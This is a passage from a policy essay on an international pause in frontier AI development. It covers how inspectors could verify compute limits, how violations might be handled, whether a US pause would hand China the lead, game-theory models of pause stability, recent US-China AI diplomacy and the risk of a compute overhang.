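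A government also has more money than a company and may have stronger reasons to cheat. If it believed that superintelligence would give it lasting power over its rivals, it might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on hiding it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept this and want checks that would make cheating vastly more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They still think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had the political will and let inspectors in.

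Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at MIRI, which wants a halt. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view from outside MIRI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three of the five work at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. The group thinks states could eventually be confident that others were keeping an agreement on large-scale AI, but that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has never faced a serious attack.

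### Finding the chips

Inspectors would begin with the chips, because very few companies can make them. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to find.

Sales records would account for most of the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of these may be in China, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there.

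Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images by its size, power lines and the heat it gives off. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. MIRI's draft agreement assumes that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. It treats detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and very difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* is less confident about finding sites that governments deliberately hide. It estimates that nobody could completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

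This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for suspicious buildings. A search might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they expect much smaller sites to matter.

The draft also has a timetable for bringing existing chips under monitoring, starting with the largest groups, or clusters:

| Time after the agreement starts | Clusters under monitoring |
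|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100s |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few places, so this would cover the bulk of them quickly. But the draft sets a legal deadline of 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips, while its timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters. A country could therefore miss the deadline without meaning to cheat, and its rivals would have to guess whether it was cheating.

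### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can count its chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. They then have to work out what the chips are doing, because most governments would want to let people keep using existing AI models, and the same chips can usually run an old model or train a new one.

The operator would keep a log of every job. Inspectors would add up the computation used by the jobs they had verified and compare the total with what the chips could have done over the same period. If the verified jobs used nearly all of the available capacity, too little would be left for a forbidden training run. The totals never match exactly, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so inspectors would have to accept a margin of error.

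Inspectors could test whether the log is accurate by rerunning random samples of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The country under inspection would control what information left the building, and the inspecting side would supply and guard the chips. Ideally only a short answer would come out, such as whether the sample matched the log. Somebody would first have to build such a centre and convince rival intelligence services that its chips contained no hidden weaknesses.

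A cruder check would limit the connections between chips. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a few dozen can answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this within a year using existing equipment, without showing anyone their code. But the limit would hamper some permitted uses, such as generating video, and would become less reliable as developers learned to train over slower links.

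Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a government would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

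Features built into the chips would reveal the most about what a chip had done, but existing versions are probably not secure enough. If fixing this required new chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Fitting separate devices to existing chips would be cheaper, but inspectors might need millions of them, and the country under inspection would worry that the devices also contained spying equipment.

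The table gives the time Scher and Thiergart expected each method to take, except in the last row, which follows Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it detects | Does it exist today? | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Missing or undeclared chips | The tools do; no complete register does | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Yes | Under 1 year |
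| Inspections of data centres | Chips missing from declared sites | Yes | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | Declared chips that have moved | Not in a secure form | 2 to 4 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Chips connected for large-scale training | Yes, with minor changes | Under 1 year |
| Power and network sensors | Work that differs from an approved pattern | Partly | Under 2 years |
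| Re-running samples of work | False entries in the log | In research only | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware, in the chip or beside it | Forbidden jobs, and tampering | Limited versions | 2 to 5 years |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any violation, if somebody talks or slips up | Yes | Little preparation |

These estimates date from November 2024 and count time only from when someone funds the work. The slower methods are not two years closer now. MIRI knew of no significant progress on secure chips when it published its draft a year after the estimates, and checks on chip use still needed a lot of development in June 2026.

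Until then, inspectors would need greater access to make up for the missing technology. For instance, they could read the code running on the chips, which requires no new inventions. But a government may consider its models as secret as the location of its nuclear weapons, so it might refuse the only checks that are ready to use.

### People who might talk

Frontier AI models have so far taken many people to build. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A secret project would also need builders, electricians and suppliers, and any of them could tell a foreign government about it. MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Paying whistleblowers might also help. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial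 wrongdoing.

Baker and colleagues like these methods because they are simple and protect the technical ones, since a government would need people to tamper with monitoring equipment. But they admit that nobody knows how well such methods would work against a small group of carefully chosen loyalists. That group could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A tip would often lead to a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no such veto, though no country has ever demanded a challenge inspection under it. The other side would still learn something from a refusal, and governments could agree in advance to treat it as evidence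 of cheating.

### A thousand hidden chips

Suppose a government keeps 1,000 H100s out of the register and uses them to train a model. The chips would cost about $31 million at the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the draft's standard precision. Lower precision doubles that speed, but the draft assumes that chips achieve only half their theoretical maximum during training, so the two adjustments cancel out.

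- Operations per second: 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.89 × 10¹⁷
- Operations per 30-day month: 9.89 × 10¹⁷ × 2,592,000 seconds = about 2.56 × 10²⁴
- Time to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴: 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁷) = about 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days

The same calculation for other sizes shows how much depends on finding the larger clusters:

| Hidden H100s | Operations per month | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
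|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2 years |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 28 hours |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is about the size at which MIRI becomes unsure whether inspectors would find it. Even if they found it on schedule, on day 10, the training run would be almost finished. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to detect a much larger target, the use of thousands of chips for several months, so this run could be smaller than what they are meant to catch.

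However, a government that broke the limit would still be far from building superintelligence. MIRI set the limit below the level at which it expected models to be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which the hidden chips could perform in five weeks. To surpass the best models of late 2026, a government would probably need far more chips, a much longer training run, or better methods.

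The main danger in a long pause is that AI methods would keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third every year, 1,000 chips could do after two years what 9,000 could do at the start. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the frontier while governments prepared defences against what came next. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, which would require stopping the methods from improving.

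### Restricting ideas

Research is much harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would not monitor clusters of up to 16, so much of the research it would ban could take place on chips people could legally keep at home or in an office. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

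But a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret team would therefore want to test its ideas on thousands of chips. Inspectors who monitored all the big clusters could compare the training code with a list of known methods and ask where anything new had come from. This is one of the most promising of the 28 measures that Scher describes. It would catch a team that used a monitored data centre, but not one with its own secret data centre.

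Scher proposes embedding auditors in organisations known to have the necessary skills, like the government inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. To protect trade secrets, AI systems could read the organisation's code and experiment records and alert a human inspector only if they found something suspicious. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. Governments would rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find hidden projects.

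Criminal penalties would probably reduce frontier AI work a great deal even without perfect detection, because investors would leave the field and most researchers would want to avoid prison. Scher guesses that this work would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure is also of little use for the hardest case, in which a government pays its own scientists to ignore the law.

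Scher considers secret data centres the biggest problem, and AI that can do research makes it worse. A hidden project currently needs both chips and rare human experts, who might reveal it. If AI could do all the research, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so governments may not have long to bring in restrictions that depend on watching people. Inspectors could check what AI models were being asked to do in monitored data centres, but not what a copied model was doing elsewhere.

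Some of the measures would be unpleasant even if they worked. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, searches of their property, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening people. Scher warns that a government could use such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and is unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions.

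### After a violation

If inspectors found the thousand chips, someone would still have to make the government that owned them stop using them. Under MIRI's draft, that government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A secret site with 10,000 chips could pass the training limit in just over a day, so other countries might feel they had to act before they were sure of a violation.

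Evidence of a violation will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments ask for an explanation first, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, and ask for a temporary shutdown of the data centres involved. It may also be unclear whether to blame a customer, the cloud company that rented out the chips, or the government behind them. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and governments to report violations they discover, so that those who stayed silent would come under suspicion.

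Sanctions are the usual next step, and governments can lift them if they turn out to be mistaken. But they work slowly, and a training run may take only weeks. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times over its nuclear programme before Iran accepted limits in 2015. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Sanctions on the United States or China would be enormously expensive for everyone else, so either country might break the pause in the expectation that others wouldn't impose them.

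Governments could also refuse to sell the offender more chips. This works best before a violation, because a country can keep using the chips it already has until they wear out or become obsolete. A long embargo encourages a country to develop its own chip industry, which Scher and Thiergart mention as a possible side effect of tighter American controls on China. If that industry succeeded, chips would be made in more factories, making inspection harder.

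Chips that need a regular digital licence to keep working would allow a much faster response. Several governments could share control of the licences, and Baker and colleagues recommend that more than one party approve any shutdown. But requiring every government to agree to a shutdown would let the accused government veto it, and requiring every government to agree to renew a licence would let any one of them cripple another's AI industry over an unrelated quarrel. Hackers who stole the keys might be able to do the same. The scheme also depends on secure hardware that is years away, and older chips in a secret stockpile would work without a licence.

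The last resort is force, and the draft cites attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents. In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so the sabotage had evidently not stopped the programme. An attack might start a war, miss a site that nobody had found, or destroy one where nobody was breaking the pause.

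A government could also respond to a violation by restarting its own AI programme. This may be the most likely response to a serious violation, because the government would need nobody's permission and would not risk immediate war. But it would end the pause. Baker and colleagues hope that the prospect of such damaging responses would deter governments from cheating, but that only works if governments expect to be caught early.

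### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The START treaty involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving certain factories. Today the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

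Much of this would carry over to AI. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few places. Inspectors could count them, seal them and track them from factory to user. Spy satellites would help, and governments could promise not to interfere with each other's, as they did in earlier treaties. The agency has often learnt about secret nuclear work from national intelligence services, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too.

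The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker on what inspectors need to see. The same chip can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one, whereas a missile is a weapon whatever its owner intends. Nuclear inspectors could also count missiles without learning how to build them, but AI inspectors may need access to code and models that a rival would want to steal.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that the computing power needed to reach a given capability shrinks by two-thirds every year, while the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb does not. An inspectorate that could find every dangerous cluster in the first year of an AI pause might therefore miss many by the fifth, unless restrictions on research slowed this decline.

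Nuclear treaties have also survived failures. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of them, and the world has lived with North Korea's bomb. MIRI thinks the world might not survive even one failure with superintelligence. But people who expect AI to become dangerous more gradually could accept detection standards closer to those for nuclear weapons, because they would expect to have time to respond to a violation.

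In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Negotiators could make a similar compromise on AI by limiting large training runs and leaving small-scale research alone. Inspectors could start checking such an agreement within about a year, mostly with methods that already exist. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept using underground tests to develop nuclear weapons after 1963, and AI researchers could keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

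## Whether a pause would shift development to China or other developers

Inspections would matter only if rival governments agreed to pause, and many critics assume that China never would. Their objection, usually some version of "China would win", combines three claims:

- If the United States paused alone, China would take the lead.
- Companies would move the work to countries with looser rules, or governments would continue it in secret.
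- The United States and China could never both pause, because each would gain by carrying on while the other stopped.

Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the others. For example, a treaty that bound China would not give it the lead, but could still fail if both sides cheated.

### Unilateral and mutual pauses

In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue from 2026, Scott Alexander makes fun of people who confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. A supporter proposes that the United States negotiate an agreement with China for both to stop, with each able to check on the other. The opponent replies that China would destroy a country that paused unilaterally.

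The supporter keeps trying to find out what the real objection is. It might be that China would refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat, or that people would lose the benefits of better AI or the chatbots they already use. The supporter takes these worries seriously and has at least a partial answer to each, such as light monitoring of data centres in both countries and agreed conditions for starting and ending the pause. But the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause until the supporter gives up.

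Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and challenges anyone who disagrees to name a campaigner who does. He quotes PauseAI, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, who all want other countries to stop too. In Krueger's plan, company leaders agree to pause if the others do, then the United States and China make the same conditional promise, and finally the pause becomes international.

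Some proposals would have the United States stop first. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause American development before any other country had agreed to stop, and Lifland would start with an American pause to bring China into negotiations. Both aim for an international agreement eventually. So the opponent in the dialogue is wrong about most campaigners, but it still matters how long the United States could safely wait for China.

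### How long the United States could pause alone

MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months but suggests that a rival would need roughly a year to catch up. The economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to show how a six-month lead could last twelve months.

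In Gan's model, the country that is behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains a lot from it while far behind, but less and less as it approaches a leader that has stopped. It has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slower.

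Suppose the follower's own research closes an amount *a* of the gap each month, diffusion closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains, and the gap is *G* when the leader stops. If *a* stays constant, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*

People usually measure a lead by how long the follower would take to close the gap at its original speed, which here is *G* ÷ (*a* + *δG*) months. If diffusion initially provides four times as much progress as the follower's own research, catching up takes about twice that long.

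But Gan inferred how much China copies from two assumptions rather than measuring it. Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated that they would be consistent if diffusion accounted for 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would close a six-month gap in six months, as in MIRI's estimate.

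China probably does more of its own research than Gan's follower, which does only the amount that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. If Parrack is right that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, China's figure could be closer to 11%. But the US government thinks a lot of American work reaches China. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

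Losing the lead might also be temporary. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits three years while the follower overtakes it. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. It has far more computing power than the follower, which no longer has anyone to copy. How much the lost lead matters therefore depends on what the follower could do with better AI in the meantime, for instance in a war or a cyberattack.

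In the model, a leading country that slowed down without stopping could keep its lead by spending just under 1% of its computing power on capabilities research. However, the follower would get closer, leaving the leader less time to react if it later wanted to stop.

Some slowdowns could even increase the danger. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed and has no rival. In the model, a rival that also races raises this to 80%, and Gan calculates how restraint by the leader would change that figure while the rival kept racing:

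| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The last two rows resemble proposals for pacing. They do badly because they slow the leader mainly when its AI is already very capable. This lets the rival catch up, so two dangerous programmes run at the same time.

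All these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. The table is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes, and even the comparison depends on an assumption nobody can test yet.

### Chinese access to American chips

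The United States could pause for longer if it also slowed China down, and it already restricts the chips that China can buy. The most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip that they need a licence to buy. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it built its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent had reason to make the controls sound effective. Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could get computing power elsewhere.

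Chinese companies could, for example, rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet instead of importing them. In mid-November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The government now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it worries that buyers there will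 pass them on.

The rule is only weeks old, so its effect on Chinese AI is unknown. Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such controls could achieve. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9, which suggests American companies could gain at least as much time by protecting their methods from theft. If China copies less than Gan assumes, chip controls would matter more and secrecy less. But none of these changes would add close to the many years Lifland thinks researchers need to make superintelligence safe.

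Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. These aims are in tension. A chip shortage gives China more reason to want the United States to stop, but also reason to suspect that a pause is another way to keep China behind.

### Whether the work would move elsewhere

Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres is the best recent evidence that AI work can move to avoid a rule. The companies could send their computing jobs abroad without moving staff or building anything. If Congress paused frontier AI, an American company could try the same.

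The November rule would do little to stop American companies from training abroad during a domestic pause. The licence requirement for Singapore and the other four countries exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, although exporters must report the sales. The exemption makes sense for a rule about China, but it would let an American company buy chips for a data centre in Singapore and train there. Congress would have to remove the exemption or write the pause to cover American companies wherever they trained.

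Foreign companies could still develop frontier AI. Many already have chips, and they could hire American researchers who no longer had frontier models to work on. Leicht fears that the whole industry would re-form abroad. Investors and researchers would probably move only if they expected the pause to last, because moving is expensive and a short pause might end before they had set up.

Relocation is a bigger problem for a long pause than for a short one. MIRI estimated that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. A one-year pause might end before that happened, but a ten-year pause would need most of the countries that could host frontier development to join, or some way to keep chips from those that refused.

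A secret government project would be harder to prevent with export controls, because the US and Chinese governments are best able to run one and already have plenty of chips. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a very large site, but each government's temptation to build one depends on what it thinks it would gain.

### The race as a game

An example with invented numbers shows why two governments might both race even though each would prefer that neither did.

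Suppose that if only one of two countries gets advanced AI, it receives 100 and the other receives nothing. If both get it, each receives 50. If both pause, each also receives 50, assuming they eventually share the benefits safely. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 400.

At a 5% risk, a country that races alone has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 400. On average it gets 95 − 20 = 75. The other results follow in the same way:

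| What happens | Your result at 5% risk | Your result at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| You race alone | 75 | 0 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −40 |
| Your rival races alone | −20 | −80 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, racing brings 75 instead of 50, and if the rival races, racing brings 27.5 instead of −20. Both countries therefore race and get 27.5 each, when they could have had 50 each by both pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a mutual pause is impossible usually have something like it in mind.

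At 20%, a country does best by copying its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing brings 50 and racing brings 0. If the rival races, pausing brings −80 and racing brings −40. A mutual pause is now stable as long as each government trusts the other to keep it, because neither can gain by cheating. With these numbers, a government should pause if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will pause.

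The threshold between the two games is a risk of 10%. Just above it, a government needs a great deal of trust to pause. At a risk of 11%, it should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will pause too. Other assumptions would move the threshold. If the delay made a mutual pause worth only 25 to each country, for example, the threshold would be 15%.

Which game governments are playing therefore depends on how risky they believe AI is, but both have to be worried for a pause to work. If Washington puts the risk at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Verification alone would not help, since Washington would be willing to race openly.

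The example also assumes that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that the risk is 5% if one races and 20% if both do, because two governments in a close race cut more corners. A country whose rival is racing then gets −20 if it stays paused and −40 if it joins in, so its threat to restart if the rival cheats becomes hard to believe. Each government would prefer to race while the other holds back.

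### How long a mutual pause could last

Gan also starts from a prisoner's dilemma and lets the two countries pay for monitoring. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other races. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other resumes development and the cheater gets only 1.0, the same as if both had raced.

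In this example, monitoring does not have to be very good to deter cheating. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough, because the cheater then gets 2.5 on average, the same as from keeping the agreement. But monitoring must not reduce either country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause (2.5 − 1.0). If it did, that country would prefer to race.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and sooner reaches the level at which the leader paused. If the follower started when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to detect the programme and restart. If it started a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though neither country had improved its AI in the meantime.

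As the catch-up time shrinks, which Gan calls the agreement's clock, inspectors have less time to catch a cheater, so they have to monitor more closely and at greater cost. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens 18.9 months into a planned three-year pause.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
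|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | They would never start |

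Gan had no evidence on which to base the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so he chose them. The main example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader can restart at once, and that passing the leader's frozen level counts as a decisive win. The follower always has 12 months to catch a leader that cheats. If that time shrinks too, the pause could last only 12.4 months. As Gan says, the 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

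The pause would probably break down sooner if China were the follower. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with a ninth of America's chips would do its own research at about a third of the American pace if it devoted the same share of them to research. Gan's follower works at only 13% of the American pace. In a version where the follower works at 27%, the pause holds until month 8, and at 42% it holds until month 2.5. China would fall between these two versions.

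A treaty could also slow the growth of computing power, which Gan takes as given. MIRI's draft agreement would let the United States and China cap the number of chips made each year. If the stock of chips grew more slowly, a secret programme would gain less by starting late. A pause that restricted only training and research would not reduce this advantage.

The low standard for monitoring is more worrying. A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that weighs its gains as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Cutting that to one in ten at the start of the pause would require inspectors to find violations about six times as fast, which would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay in the example. People who think one secret project could end in extinction would be unlikely to accept the cheaper monitoring.

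Very high risk can also weaken the agreement. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks, including a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, even if the follower cheats. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart does not deter it until safety research has made a race more survivable. With these higher risks, the pause is stable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

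Gan concludes that such agreements are "hard, but not out of reach". The model leaves out renewal and renegotiation, which could make a pause last longer, but none of the versions in the table lasts as long as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two sides would have to say about them.

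The US and Chinese governments did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House said both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. But the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), referred to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". An agreement that limited superintelligence in the usual sense would need a much more careful definition.

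Neither government promised to slow down. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue that includes exchanges on model testing and serious incidents but no commitment on the pace of development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Still, hotlines and exchanges between officials are among the early steps in MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty. Analysts also told CBS News that the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, as reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

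According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but a country can keep such a promise while building stronger AI as fast as it can. Bessent also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

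In public, Xi sounds more worried than Trump. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen, he asked China and the United States to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump rejected global regulation that could stifle AI but admitted that AI had harmful elements (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's statements fit Krueger's view that China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating AI.

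But Xi did not propose a pause. Shared rules would also suit China because it is behind, and a leader can call for human control while his country's companies race to develop AI. The Chinese government does not sound as if it is preparing to stop. After the September summit, it described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

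There is less evidence about Chinese scientists. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue mentions successful low-level discussions with them but gives no names or details. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary that called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. It was about cooperation in general, so it is weak evidence on whether Chinese researchers would support a halt.

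If the presidents mean what they say, the United States, rather than China, now treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, since Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. American opponents of a pause usually ask whether China would agree to one, but on the public evidence, China has at least as much reason to ask that about the United States. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

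## Whether the time gained would make AI safer

In Gan's main example, a mutual pause holds for about a year and a half. Whether such a pause is worth having depends on what researchers could do during it and what companies would do after it ended. Some critics think a pause could be more dangerous than no pause, because companies would come out of it with a large stock of chips and methods they had not yet used.

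### How a pause can store up a jump

A pause could create a compute overhang, a store of computing power that companies could not use for large training runs until the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten explains that AI improves through better methods and better, cheaper hardware. A ban on large training runs might slow the search for methods slightly, but hardware would keep improving. When the ban ended, companies would rush to use everything that had built up, and AI would improve in one leap. Gradual progress seems safer because researchers can find faults in a fairly simple system before they face a much stronger one.

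Hardware and methods multiply each other's effect:

effective compute = hardware × algorithmic efficiency

Here "hardware" means the number of operations in a training run, and "algorithmic efficiency" means how much ability developers get from each operation, compared with today. Doubling both quadruples the run's effective compute.

Suppose governments cap training runs at today's largest size for two years, while the hardware available for a single run triples each year. When the cap lifts, companies can immediately use nine times as much hardware for a single run as the cap allowed.

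The largest run would also have grown ninefold without a cap, so companies end up no further ahead than they would have been. But they have skipped the models in between and missed whatever they would have learned from building and studying them.

If chip production is capped too, the jump is smaller. If the stock of chips tripled in the year before the pause, two-thirds of today's chips were made in that year. Factories that kept making the same number each year would bring the stock after two years to 1 + ⅔ + ⅔, or about 2.3 times today's.

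| Policy during a two-year pause | Hardware after two years (today = 1) | Jump in the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Training capped, chips unrestricted | 9 | 9 times, at once |
| Training capped, chip production held at last year's level | 2.3 | 2.3 times, at once |
| Training capped, no new chips | 1 | None |
| Training capped, chips unrestricted, limit then tripled every six months | 9, rising to 27 a year later | 3 times, on three occasions |

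Lifting the limit in steps helps less than it seems to. In the last row, hardware keeps tripling each year while regulators raise the limit, so to catch up they have to let the largest run grow 27-fold in a year, when it would normally triple. If they only tripled the limit each year, it would stay at a ninth of the available hardware as long as hardware kept tripling too.

Raising the limit in steps works much better if chip production stays level. The stock of chips would then be three times today's after three years, so regulators could raise the limit gradually during the third year, at the usual threefold rate, and finish without a jump.

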